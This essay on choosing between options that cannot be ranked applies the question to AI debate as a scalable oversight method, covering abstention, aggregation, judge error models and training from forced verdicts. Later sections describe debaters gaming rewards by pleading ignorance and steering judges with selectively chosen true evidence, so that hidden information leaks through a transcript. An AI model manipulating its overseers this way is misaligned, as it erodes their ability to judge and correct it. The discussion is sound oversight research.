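In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from using a formal lottery, such as a coin toss. A judge who tries to pick arbitrarily may be favouring the debater who spoke last, whereas a fair coin has no such bias and other people can check the toss. A coin can also be fair to the people affected. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to one of them.

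In graver cases, tossing a coin can seem badly out of place. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in wartime France who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, whose other son had died in the war. Sartre held that no reasons or values existed before the young man chose. Most people would say he had strong reasons on both sides, and would still be disturbed if he decided by tossing a coin.

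On Chang's account, a coin flip suits equal options, and these are not equal. If they were, a slightly better army pension would settle the matter, but it plainly would not. Thomas Nagel, quoted in Boot's *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values* (2020), gave a different explanation: the choice is arbitrary in the troubling sense that reasons are lacking where they are needed. Whichever option the student chooses, he acts against serious reasons that he cannot claim to have outweighed.

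Rational choice theory can hardly account for this discomfort. In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues that under this theory no choice is difficult in principle, because someone maximising a value can at most find the calculation hard. If neither option is better, the coin cannot leave the student with the worse one. The objection to the coin must therefore be about something other than the outcome, such as what he could say to his mother afterwards.

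A judge who tosses a coin must still account for the decision, and can explain why both plans were acceptable, why other plans were not, and what each side stood to lose. The coin toss replaces only the final choice between the two plans, for which no honest judge could have given a reason.

### Splitting the difference

A compromise looks more respectful of both sides. Boot discusses an example that Avishai Margalit took from the Bible, in which Abraham wants to buy a burial plot from Ephron. Ephron asks for 400 pieces of silver and Abraham wants to pay 300, so they can meet at 350. Each gives up 50 pieces, and they can see that the concessions are equal because both count in silver.

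Suppose the city puts cameras in half its districts, preventing 40 assaults and causing 140 extra wrongful stops. Calling this a compromise with equal concessions assumes that 40 assaults matter as much as 140 wrongful stops. That is the break-even rate of 3.5 stops per assault, which the judge had no reason to adopt. Boot argues that incommensurable values never have a point of equivalence, so no compromise can be the single right balance between them.

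The half-and-half plan never beats both other plans either, whatever the rate, though all three tie at a rate of 3.5. A different compromise can do better. Suppose the city puts cameras only where assaults are most common, preventing 60 of the 80 assaults for 140 extra stops. The table compares each plan with using patrols everywhere, again measured in wrongful stops.

| Stops per assault | Cameras everywhere | Cameras in half the districts | Cameras where assaults are most common |
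|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −120 | −60 | −20 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | +70 |
| 6 | +200 | +100 | +220 |

The targeted cameras are better than cameras everywhere at every permissible weight, because putting cameras everywhere would prevent 20 more assaults but add 140 stops, or 7 stops per assault. The targeted cameras are still unranked against the patrols, which remain better if preventing an assault is worth less than about 2.3 stops. A compromise may therefore be well worth finding, but this one is good because of where assaults happen, not because it is halfway.

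Mixing two options can also spoil what was valuable in both. If Sartre's student alternated every month between his mother and the Free French, he would not help either much. Boot gives the example of Gauguin, who gave up his banking career and left his family to paint in Tahiti. A balanced life might have given him neither great art nor an ideal marriage.

Some compromises avoid weights by following a rule. John Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they most benefit the worst-off. In Boot's illustration, the poorest group would earn 200 under an egalitarian policy, 100 under a policy that maximises total welfare, and 300 under the difference principle. But the principle would also favour a society where the poorest group earns 200 and the richest 10,000 over one where the poorest earns 100 and the richest 200. Anyone who thinks the first society is too unequal has to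 go back to weighing welfare against fairness.

Boot rightly concludes that any compromise between such values contains "a significant element of arbitrariness", but a judge still cannot choose a compromise that no permissible weighting of the values supports. This rules out many compromises, including putting cameras everywhere once the targeted plan is available.

### Keeping what is already there

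A judge might prefer to wait. Waiting makes sense when new information is coming, but the debaters have already settled the facts, so it helps only if the judge comes to weigh the values differently. Meanwhile, the city's current policy continues. If the city uses patrols now, waiting a year means keeping them for another year.

The economist Truman Bewley turned this into a rule that you keep the default option unless you prefer an alternative to it. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) calls this an inertia condition. Under this rule, a city with patrols would switch to cameras only if the cameras prevented more than 140 assaults, because above that number cameras are better at every permissible weight.

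A rule of keeping the default is predictable and avoids the cost of switching back and forth. But it makes the outcome depend heavily on past choices. A city that already had cameras preventing 80 assaults would keep them, while a neighbouring city with patrols and otherwise the same facts would keep its patrols. The rule also doesn't help a city that is starting afresh and has no default.

### Can a commitment create a reason?

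Chang's answer depends on her view that the options are on a par. *Hard Choices* distinguishes two sources of reasons. "Given" reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as the fact that a career in law pays well. A person creates "will-based" reasons by putting their will behind some feature of an option, which makes that feature count for more. If law and philosophy are on a par as careers, one person can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while another can commit to financial security and may have most reason to become a lawyer.

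Nobody has to commit, and a person may instead "drift" into law because it is the easiest path or will please their parents. Chang considers this rational too, since the given reasons do not count against it. But she thinks people who commit help make themselves who they are.

The obvious worry is that this creates reasons from nothing. In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) objects that if deciding to do something gave a person a reason to do it, a decision could make a previously unjustified action mandatory. Broome thinks intentions bind people through consistency. Someone who intends an end, and keeps intending it, must also intend the necessary means, but this does not show that the end was worth having.

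Chang has a good answer to the most alarming version of the objection. Given reasons limit what people can will, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. For Chang, to commit is to will that something be a reason, not to form an intention or a plan. She compares this with stipulating what a word means, since both presuppose that they can succeed. She adds, following Kant, that if all our reasons came from outside us, we would be slaves to them.

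This only partly answers the worry. Before the commitment, either career was acceptable. Afterwards, one of them may be a mistake, though only the person's will has changed. The comparison with words shows that people who commit believe they are creating reasons, but they could be wrong about that. Chang's account will appeal to someone who already finds it plausible that people can create reasons by committing, but the argument is unlikely to persuade Broome.

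Even if an AI judge could commit to something, a judge's commitment would shape the lives of people who never made it, unlike the student's, which would shape his own life. Chang also says a commitment need not bind anyone in the future, since a person can undo it a moment later. A promise is different, because it gives someone else a reasonable expectation. If a judge announces a way of weighing future cases and residents plan around it, their expectations are a reason to keep to it that does not depend on Chang's theory.

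### A loss in two permissible steps

Suppose the city starts with the improved cameras, which prevent 85 assaults. At a spring review, the judge replaces them with patrols, which is permissible because neither option is better. By autumn the improved cameras are no longer available, but the original ones are. The judge replaces the patrols with these, which is also permissible. The original cameras prevent only 80 assaults and lead to the same 280 wrongful stops as the improved ones. The city is now worse off than when it started, although the judge never replaced a plan with a worse one.

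Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could charge for each swap. Chang described a version of it in 1997. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses it to argue that rational people must have complete preferences, meaning that for any two options they prefer one or are indifferent. His argument is about preferences, but it applies equally to a judge who treats options as unranked when choosing.

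The judge could have kept the patrols, so the loss was avoidable. Gustafsson therefore asks which step was the mistake, if the judge knew in the spring what choice would come in the autumn. He argues that it cannot be the autumn swap, because the improved cameras were gone by then and only the options still available should have mattered. He concludes that the mistake was giving up the improved cameras in the spring, whatever the judge did afterwards.

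This suggests a cautious rule: don't take a step that might leave you with something worse than you could have now, if it can't lead to anything better. Gustafsson then shows how the rule itself can cause a loss. In a version with our numbers, the judge knows from the start that the city will receive these offers in order, and that accepting one ends the process:

1. Cameras that prevent 85 assaults.
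2. Cameras that prevent 80 assaults.
3. The usual patrols.
4. A final choice between cameras that prevent 90 assaults and patrols with five more wrongful stops than usual.

The judge reasons backwards. At the final step the judge could choose either option, so it is safer to take the usual patrols at step 3 than to risk ending with the worse patrols. Step 2 is therefore a choice between the 80-assault cameras and the usual patrols, and the judge could again choose either. Refusing the first offer might then lead to the 80-assault cameras, and cannot lead to anything better than the 85-assault cameras. So the cautious judge accepts the first offer, although refusing the first three offers would have made the 90-assault cameras available.

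### Remembering what you turned down

A judge can avoid all this by taking past choices into account. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, suggests never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. A judge who had given up the improved cameras would then keep the patrols in the autumn. In the sequence of four offers, the judge could safely wait for the 90-assault cameras, because refusing the usual patrols would rule out choosing worse patrols later.

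The policy never requires a judge who looks ahead to choose a worse option over a better one. Suppose it rules out the original cameras because they are worse than the improved ones. If the patrols were worse than the original cameras, they would also be worse than the improved ones, and a judge who had looked ahead would never have given up the improved cameras for them. Thornley is arguing against the claim that advanced AI systems must have complete preferences or else pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards. Petersen proves a similar result for a rule about whole plans, including some cases with uncertain outcomes, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023).

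Never swapping unranked options would also prevent the loss, but it can mean missing a gain. A city with the original cameras might get the improved ones only by switching to patrols first, which a judge who refuses every unranked swap would never do. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth withdraws his earlier claim that an agent can refuse to trade in either direction without following a dominated strategy.

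Gustafsson thinks that policies like Thornley's give the past an importance it does not have. Some philosophers say you should stick to a plan even when you now prefer to abandon it, and he objects that acting against your own preference is irrational. Others say you should care about whether you have been exploited, which he regards as caring about sunk costs. The most modest proposal is to follow a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson accepts that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but he can't see what would be irrational about departing from a plan when you have no preference either way.

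He may be right that the autumn swap, considered by itself, breaks no rule, but the judge doesn't need to show that it does. Keeping the patrols is also permissible, and a judge who habitually follows such plans avoids the loss. The money pump is therefore a good argument for having a policy about unranked options, but only a weak argument for pretending that they are ranked.

### One judge, many districts

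The same loss can occur without swaps. Suppose a judge chooses between cameras and patrols for two districts. In the north, cameras would prevent 85 more assaults than patrols and cause 280 more wrongful stops. In the south, they would prevent 80 more and cause 280 more. The judge picks patrols for the north and cameras for the south. Each choice is permissible on its own, but together they prevent 80 additional assaults, while the opposite choices would have prevented 85 with the same number of wrongful stops.

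A judge who tosses a coin in each of the two districts will reach the bad combination a quarter of the time. Over ten such pairs, the chance of reaching it at least once is about 94%. Picking case by case has the same weakness unless the judge remembers earlier picks and applies Thornley's idea to the verdicts as a group.

The simplest remedy is to choose one permissible rate, such as 4 stops per assault, and use it everywhere. If only the total numbers of assaults and stops matter, no other combination of verdicts can then do better on one count without doing worse on the other. Any combination that did would score higher at a rate of 4, but the judge has already chosen the higher-scoring plan in every district. The choice of 4 over 3 or 5 may still be arbitrary, even made by lot, but the judge makes it only once.

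A judge who dislikes this false precision can start with the whole range of rates and use verdicts to narrow it. Rejecting the 85-assault cameras is consistent only with rates of about 3.3 or less, so the judge would then also reject the 80-assault ones. After enough cases, the judge might look exactly like someone who had believed in a single rate from the start, but Petersen argues that this appearance is misleading. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but either destination was acceptable when it set off.

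Consistency also matters to the people concerned. If two districts have identical facts and only one gets cameras, residents of either could reasonably ask why the judge treated them differently, even though the totals are no worse than if the verdicts were reversed. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs does not answer their question. He explains the mother's coin toss by saying that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly, and the same could be true of a verdict that departs from an earlier one without explanation.

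A fixed rate should still be open to revision. If a judge moves from 3 to 4 after deciding the northern case and before the southern one, the result is the combination that wastes five assaults. That may be acceptable if the judge is correcting a mistake, having learned something about how badly wrongful stops affect people or found a flaw in the earlier reasoning. But if only the judge's mood has changed, the residents of both districts can fairly complain.

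## Can the debate game handle options that cannot be ranked?

In the simplest debate game, the judge has to name a winner. If Alice answers "cameras" and Bob answers "patrols", one of them gets the reward even when the judge thinks neither plan is better. But the debaters choose their own answers, so either could try to win by claiming that the question has no definite answer. The difficulty is deciding when the judge should accept that claim.

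### Too dissimilar to compare

In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered debates over options that cannot be ranked. In their holiday example, Alice could argue that nobody can confidently choose between Bali and Alaska because they are too dissimilar to compare. To defeat her, Bob must find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. If he says that Bali is warmer, Alice might reply that Alaska has glaciers, and she wins if the judge cannot weigh warmth against glaciers. She has no such reply if Bob shows that Bali would suit the traveller better in every way that matters.

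The judge should reward a plea of ignorance only if the debater successfully argues for it. Otherwise "nobody can know" would be a safe answer to every question, and debate would be useless. Irving and colleagues warn that experimenters would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice a debater who gave a confident answer when they should have pleaded ignorance, if the opponent could not win by pointing this out.

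A lot depends on how readily the judge calls two advantages incomparable. Almost every option has some advantage over its rival, so if any difference in kind were enough to make advantages incomparable, Alice could plead ignorance about cameras that prevented 80 assaults and caused one extra wrongful stop. The judge therefore also has to consider the size of the advantages.

Irving and colleagues also give an example from board games. The debaters have 100 moves to show who would win a long game, and Alice claims that this is too few. They test her claim by playing, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable, and otherwise Alice's claim was justified.

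But the board game has a right answer, which a longer debate would reveal. A longer debate about Bali and Alaska might reveal nothing more, because perhaps neither holiday is better. Irving and colleagues treat both cases as ignorance. "Undetermined" is a more neutral label, since a judge can accept it without deciding whether the ranking is hidden or doesn't exist.

Unranked options also complicate one proposed test of whether debate is working. Under this test, a debate has failed if, at the end, each new statement still swings the judge to the other side. But when neither option is better, a sensible judge might swing this way, as each statement draws attention to a different value. The swings could mean that the right answer is "undetermined", or that the debaters are good at manipulating the judge.

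### Considerations that do not add up

Debate saves time by narrowing a large dispute to one small point. Irving and colleagues admit that this is sure to work only when the considerations combine through a simple operation such as addition.

The camera case shows why addition helps. At a rate of 4 wrongful stops per assault, Alice can claim that the cameras' benefit exceeds their harm by the equivalent of 40 wrongful stops, because 80 × 4 − 280 = 40. If her total is wrong, her figure for assaults or her figure for stops must also be wrong, and Bob can trace the error to one district and then to one police report. The judge can ignore everything else while checking that report, because the rest adds the same amount to the total whatever the judge finds.

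Suppose that wrongful stops do more harm when they are concentrated, because residents begin to feel targeted, and that *n* stops in one neighbourhood do *n*²/10 units of harm. If the 280 stops fall evenly on 28 neighbourhoods, each gets 10 stops and the total harm is 280. If they all fall on one neighbourhood, the harm is 7,840. A judge who examines a single stop sees the same event in both cases. The debaters can narrow the dispute to a neighbourhood but no further. Even that requires the judge to have a formula, and many people could not say how their considerations combine.

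The problem remains open. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper about using AI agents for safety research, warns that people could wrongly combine correct pieces of research into overconfident conclusions. The post of the same name adds that debate may not work because it has no good way to aggregate correlated evidence. Ten studies of wrongful stops are weaker evidence if they all use the same police database, and a judge who reads only one of them cannot see that they share it.

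Some values concern a whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse a rule that chooses which of two people receives a benefit in each of two equally likely situations. The person judging the rule cares mostly about equality and slightly about family, and is related to one of the two people. When this person considers one situation alone, equality supports neither answer, because the equal choice depends on what the rule does in the other situation, so the answers reveal only the preference for family. A system that fits those answers will favour the relative in both situations, which is nearly the worst rule by the person's own standards.

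Flanigan and Si prove that no learning method can recover the weight of such a value from these comparisons alone. A judge who wants wrongful stops spread evenly between two districts has a similar difficulty. If the city has already chosen a plan for the south, the debaters can mention it when they argue about the north. But if the judge's verdicts are training a system that will later decide for both districts, the debaters have no settled southern plan to mention.

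### Claims about what the judge prefers

Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) returns to the holiday example, with debaters who know a lot about the judge's values. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater says Bali is far too hot, and the Bali debater replies, "You prefer too hot to too cold." The Alaska debater then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and loses when the Bali debater points out that it is January. In other branches of the argument, a debater calls a drawback insignificant compared with the length of the trip, or claims that there are no larger considerations.

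These debaters are arguing about weights, which they treat as facts about the judge. This is reasonable for a holiday, because the judge can check by introspection whether heat is worse than cold, just as the person comparing coffee with tea was the authority on which tasted better. The claim that there are no larger considerations is harder to check directly, but the opponent can refute it by naming one.

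Even here, a preference for heat is only a ranking, so the judge cannot learn from it how much heat matters compared with the cost of the flight.

Irving and Askell also allow ties. They expect ties to be common between strong debaters, because anyone who disagrees with a true statement should lose. A tie of this kind means that the debaters agree on an answer, such as "Bali". It doesn't mean that the holidays are unranked, unless the debaters agree on "undetermined".

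Irving and Askell recommend giving up on questions that people judge badly, so that AI systems don't give falsely confident answers. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, though a driver whose brakes have failed must immediately swerve one way or the other. For the city, inaction would mean keeping the current policy.

### How to prove that a choice is undetermined

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how a judge could test the claim. The judge accepts three answers, "cameras", "patrols" and "undetermined", and everyone agrees that the permissible weights run from 2 to 6 wrongful stops per assault. At a rate of *r*, the cameras' lead over the patrols, measured in stops, is

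D(*r*) = 80*r* − 280.

A debater proves "undetermined" by naming two permissible rates that rank the plans in opposite orders. Rates of 3 and 4 work, because D(3) = −40 and D(4) = +40. The judge only has to confirm that both rates are in the range and check the arithmetic.

To refute "undetermined", the opponent must show that all the permissible rates agree. There are infinitely many of them, but for a linear score like this one, the two endpoints are enough. Any rate between 2 and 6 is a mixture of the two, *r* = 2(1 − *t*) + 6*t*, with *t* between 0 and 1. It follows that

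D(*r*) = (1 − *t*)D(2) + *t*D(6).

If D is positive at both endpoints, it is positive everywhere between them. Cameras that prevented 150 assaults would lead by 20 stops at a rate of 2 and by 620 at a rate of 6, so a debater who answered "undetermined" would lose to one who answered "cameras".

Under these rules, "undetermined" wins only when it is the right answer. With 80 assaults, it beats both other answers, so two good debaters will both choose it and tie. With 150, they will both choose "cameras". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. When options cannot be ranked, a protocol can meet that standard only if it allows an answer such as "undetermined".

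Adding more values changes the method little. Suppose the judge also counts the loss of privacy from cameras, and may reasonably value it at anywhere from 0 to 100 wrongful stops. Cameras that prevent 150 assaults now trail by 80 stops in the worst case, because 150 × 2 − 280 − 100 = −80, but still lead by 620 in the best, so the choice is now undetermined. Twenty such ranges would have about a million combinations of endpoints, but a debater would need only the one that most favours the cameras and the one that least favours them.

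This shortcut requires the ranges to be independent. If any reasonable judge who cares a lot about privacy must also care a lot about wrongful stops, some combinations are not permissible, and the debaters must settle which ones are. The score must also be linear, because otherwise the cameras might lead at both ends of the range and trail in the middle. Debate can still handle a nonlinear score, because the opponent can refute a claim about every permissible rate by naming one exception.

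### Who sets the range?

So far, everyone has agreed on the range from 2 to 6. The table shows how much the outcome depends on that range when the number of wrongful stops is fixed at 280. A tie at one end of the range counts as undetermined.

| Permissible stops per assault | Assaults prevented for which the choice is undetermined |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 70 to 93 |
| 2 to 6 | 47 to 140 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 to 280 |
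| 0 to 6 | 47 or more |

The last row includes someone who thinks no number of prevented assaults can justify a wrongful stop. If that view is permissible, the cameras can never win.

A debater who answers "undetermined" therefore gains by widening the range of acceptable weights, and the opponent gains by narrowing it. The warning about pleading ignorance applies here too, because a debater who can always persuade the judge to accept one more extreme weight will always win. Fixing the range before the debate would let the judge stop the debaters from widening it, but would also stop them from correcting it. A city council could publish a range, but it would then have to justify 2 and 6 as the limits.

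An experimenter could check whether debaters plead "undetermined" too often by including some questions on which one plan is better on every value. "Undetermined" should always lose those debates. But the experimenter could not use these questions to tell whether the range of weights from 2 to 6 was too wide, because any range of positive weights would give the same answers.

### What training learns from a forced verdict

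If the judge must choose between "cameras" and "patrols", the verdict still becomes a training signal. Suppose a large panel of judges has rates spread evenly from 2 to 6. The cameras then win 62.5% of the verdicts, or about 68% if they prevent 85 assaults.

Under the vote-share rewards that Kenton and colleagues used, Alice would get 0.625 on average and Bob 0.375. A system rewarded this way does best by answering "cameras" every time rather than five times in eight. Training thus treats a hard choice as a mild preference, and the trained system may give everyone the same answer.

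Which option training favours depends on who is on the panel. If the judges' weights were instead spread evenly in assaults per stop, the cameras' share would fall to about 36% and training would favour the patrols.

Developers often fit a model to human choices and then train the AI system against it. Often this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge picks one over the other. Fitted to the panel's verdicts comparing each camera option with the patrols, this model would score the improved cameras slightly higher than the original ones. It would predict that judges choose the improved cameras over the originals about 56% of the time, when in fact every judge would.

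This mismatch is a statistical version of the small-improvement test. If the verdicts split only because judges made random errors in reading a single scale, a slightly improved plan should beat the original only slightly more than half the time. A split between the cameras and the patrols, together with near-unanimity about which camera plan is better, suggests that the judges trade off values differently. It does not show whether any of them is right.

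A single judge can produce the same pattern. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model a person with two competing values who has to choose between incomparable options. Each time, the person draws a fresh weight for the first value, centred on an intended weight *t*. The probability of choosing the first option is then approximately

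Φ( [*t*Δ₁ + (1 − *t*)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are its advantages on the two values, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In the camera case, Δ₁ is 80 and Δ₂ is −280. A judge who intends a rate of 4 stops per assault has *t* = 0.8. If τ is 0.04, the rate will fall between about 3.2 and 5.3 roughly two-thirds of the time. The formula gives the cameras a 71% chance of winning, or 79% if they prevent 85 assaults. The judge chooses the better of the two camera plans almost every time.

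Someone studying these verdicts could easily conclude that the judge is applying a single scale carelessly. Benavoli and colleagues show that this matters when an AI assistant must either act or let a person decide. In their model, an assistant that has learned from forced choices and is certain of what it learned never does best by deferring to the person. If the person can instead report that two options are incomparable, and is otherwise rational, deferring is never a dominated choice. This is a mathematical result about an idealised assistant, but it gives developers a reason not to treat every split verdict as carelessness.

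### Letting the judge abstain

People seem to struggle with forced comparisons. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people who each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging or expressing discomfort. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in two or more of the choices. One participant had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live 10 more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live 20. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. The interviews show that decisions are often difficult, but they don't show that the options were unranked, since people also hedge when they are merely unsure of the answer.

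Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should hit their mother or a thousand strangers has strong reasons on both sides, while someone deciding whether it should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag has hardly any reason on either side. When people are forced to choose, their answer looks like a confident judgement in both cases.

In their simulations, a learning system needed considerably fewer questions when the simulated people could report indecision, even if they did not say which kind it was. The camera case suggests why. If the judge decides for the cameras, the system learns only that the judge's rate was above 3.5 this time. But if the judge abstains because of conflict, the system learns that 3.5 is inside the range of rates the judge takes seriously. It could then look for the ends of that range by varying the number of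 assaults.

Developers would need training methods that can use these answers. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), current methods discard incomparable pairs. Discarding them removes the false preference, but the system will still face such choices after training and will have learned nothing about them. The paper instead treats incomparability as a separate kind of feedback. *DPO Unchained* (2025) proposes a model for training language models in which people can rank some chains of options completely but abstain on certain pairs.

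If the trained system represents what it has learned by giving each option a single number, any two options are either ranked or exactly equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes the same point about economic theory, where assuming that a consumer's preferences are complete rules out incommensurable options.

Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the negative of that score, mainly to discourage a losing debater from gambling on misleading arguments. With these scores, a judge could give both debaters 0 when neither plan is better. But if the answers "cameras" and "patrols" both earn 0, training favours neither, and the system will keep whatever leaning it had before. To teach the system to recognise a hard choice, the judge has to reward the answer "undetermined" when a debater proves it.

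### Verdicts that small errors would overturn

Recent theoretical work tries to make debate safe against the judge's mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose up to that fraction of the questions and rewrite the judge's answers to them. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument survives whatever Bob rewrites.

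This rule resembles the test for "undetermined", but it lets Bob replace the judge's exchange rate with any other permissible one instead of rewriting a few answers. Alice can then defend "the cameras are better" only if that holds at every permissible rate. If she can defend neither that claim nor "the patrols are better", the choice is undetermined.

Irving's version leaves open how to measure the fraction. It could be a fraction of the questions that people normally face, or of the questions that come up in debates between trained systems. Debaters might steer towards questions that are rare in ordinary life and that people usually get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then offer little protection.

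In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many questions have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that larger teams with more time might sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Developers could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, though Irving was not very satisfied with this option. It would base the level of protection on how high ε can go before progress stops, rather than on how often people are wrong.

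Value judgements make the problem worse. "How many wrongful stops is one assault worth?" may be one question among millions, but its answer can decide the verdict in every district. Bob could change that answer and use hardly any of his allowance. And if 3 and 5 are both permissible answers, neither is an error in the sense that Irving's assumption requires.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile. Suppose she claims that most papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and the judge will accept a majority as proof. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, one mistake would overturn her conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50 to look for a mistake, so the rules let him win by pointing out that her argument is this fragile.

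If she says that two-thirds of the papers support it, her argument is sturdier. Her conclusion can be false only if she has misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. In that case, when Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, his chance of finding a false claim is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four. He can repeat the check until he is confident, without reading every paper.

Li and colleagues extend this to arguments with several levels of supporting claims. If Bob's chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, it is at least 1/ρ^*d* over *d* levels. They also prove that no other protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which debaters can question but not look inside. They doubt that anyone could open the box completely. A judge who states a range of exchange rates opens it slightly, because the debaters can then work out many verdicts themselves.

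The protocol can expose a fragile argument, but some hard choices don't produce one. Alice might report the views of 99 judges, whose rates are spread evenly from 2 to 6, and claim that a majority favour the cameras. About 62 of them do. She would have to be wrong about 13 of those judges before the majority disappeared, so Bob's chance of catching a false claim on each try would be at least 13 in 62, or about 21%. This makes her argument nearly as sturdy as the one from two-thirds of the papers. Her claim is true and well supported, but the plans are still unranked.

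A fragile argument can also have a true conclusion. For a judge with a fixed rate of 3.5, cameras that prevented 81 assaults would be better than the patrols, but a mistake about a single assault would remove their lead. Alice could lose that debate unless she found a sturdier argument. A judge who is uncertain about the rate has good reason to distrust such a narrow lead, but that doesn't show that neither plan is better.

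### Steering the judge with true statements

Debaters can also influence how a judge sees a question without stating anything false. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and an honest debater can prove it in several ways. If that debater also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, it can choose true evidence that suggests this cause. The judge will then reach the correct verdict but also absorb a message about maintenance that neither side debated.

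In their mathematical version, one debater reports a probability in each of many rounds, and the other may challenge it. The first debater shifts every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. If the shifts are small enough, they change the debater's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But information about the hidden fact accumulates over the rounds, until the transcript may reveal a large part of it.

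As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger test a series of reports for persistent shifts in one direction. Under their assumptions, an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose shifts are large enough for the test to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more checking, and smaller shifts can still go undetected.

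The theorem is about how much information a transcript contains, not whether a judge's opinion changes, so it does not show that people would be misled this way. But hard choices give a debater an unusually good opportunity to mislead. When the facts determine the verdict, selective evidence can change the judge's other impressions but not the verdict. In the camera case, however, Alice could describe several assaults in detail and mention the wrongful stops only as a total. If this moved the judge's rate from 3.4 to 3.6, the verdict would reverse.

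The test for drift would be difficult to apply here. It compares each report with human judgement, which is the correct standard in the model, but no such standard exists for choosing between two permissible rates. The judge could write down a rate before the debate and revisit it afterwards to see whether the debate had changed it, but would still have to decide whether Alice had given a good reason for the change.

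## How well do human and AI judges weigh unlike values?

So far, the judge in the camera case has treated weights from 2 to 6 wrongful stops per assault as permissible, however the question is phrased. Experiments suggest that few people or language models are this consistent, and that the usual way of collecting their verdicts hides much of the inconsistency.

### Weights that depend on the question

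In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), the psychologists Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic asked people about two road-safety programmes. One would cut the year's deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. The first saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, so it breaks even if a life is valued at about $614,000.

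About two-thirds of the people who chose between the programmes took the more expensive one, which suggests that they valued a life at more than $614,000. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. More than nine in ten gave a number that valued a life at less than $614,000. The usual explanation is that people who choose look first at which option is better on the more important value, whereas people who fill in a number think about how much of one thing to give up for the other.

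*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a similar experiment by the same researchers, about two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach. The two groups' answers again differed predictably. Researchers agree that such reversals happen but still debate why. One explanation is that people often have no weight in mind until someone asks. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Bryce Goodman quotes Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic's view that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

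The range of outcomes can distort weights too. Suppose a judge in the camera case divides 100 points between the two values, giving 60 to preventing assaults and 40 to avoiding wrongful stops. If the points cover the whole gap between the plans, which is 80 assaults and 280 stops, then preventing one assault counts as much as avoiding (60/80)/(40/280), or 5.25, wrongful stops. If the cameras prevented only 8 assaults and the judge still gave preventing them 60 points, each assault would count as much as 52.5 stops, and the cameras would still win 60 to 40. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people who rate importance directly adjust their ratings too little when the range changes. Swing weighting is meant to prevent this mistake, but it works only if people think about the size of the gap.

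A single stated rate is therefore less informative than it seems, and asking the judge for the rate in several ways would be safer. If a judge chooses the cameras, which implies a rate above 3.5, but then says a rate of 2.5 would make the plans equal, both figures belong in the range until the judge can explain which one was a mistake.

### Refusing to trade

Some people refuse to say how much of one value they would trade for another. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a transplant to save a young boy's life, or on things like equipment and doctors' salaries. In another version, the administrator could save only one of two sick boys.

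People thought better of an administrator who found it difficult to choose which of two boys to save and took a long time to decide. But they thought worse of an administrator who hesitated between a boy and money, even one who saved the boy in the end. Tetlock calls the second choice a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, and people object to anyone even considering it.

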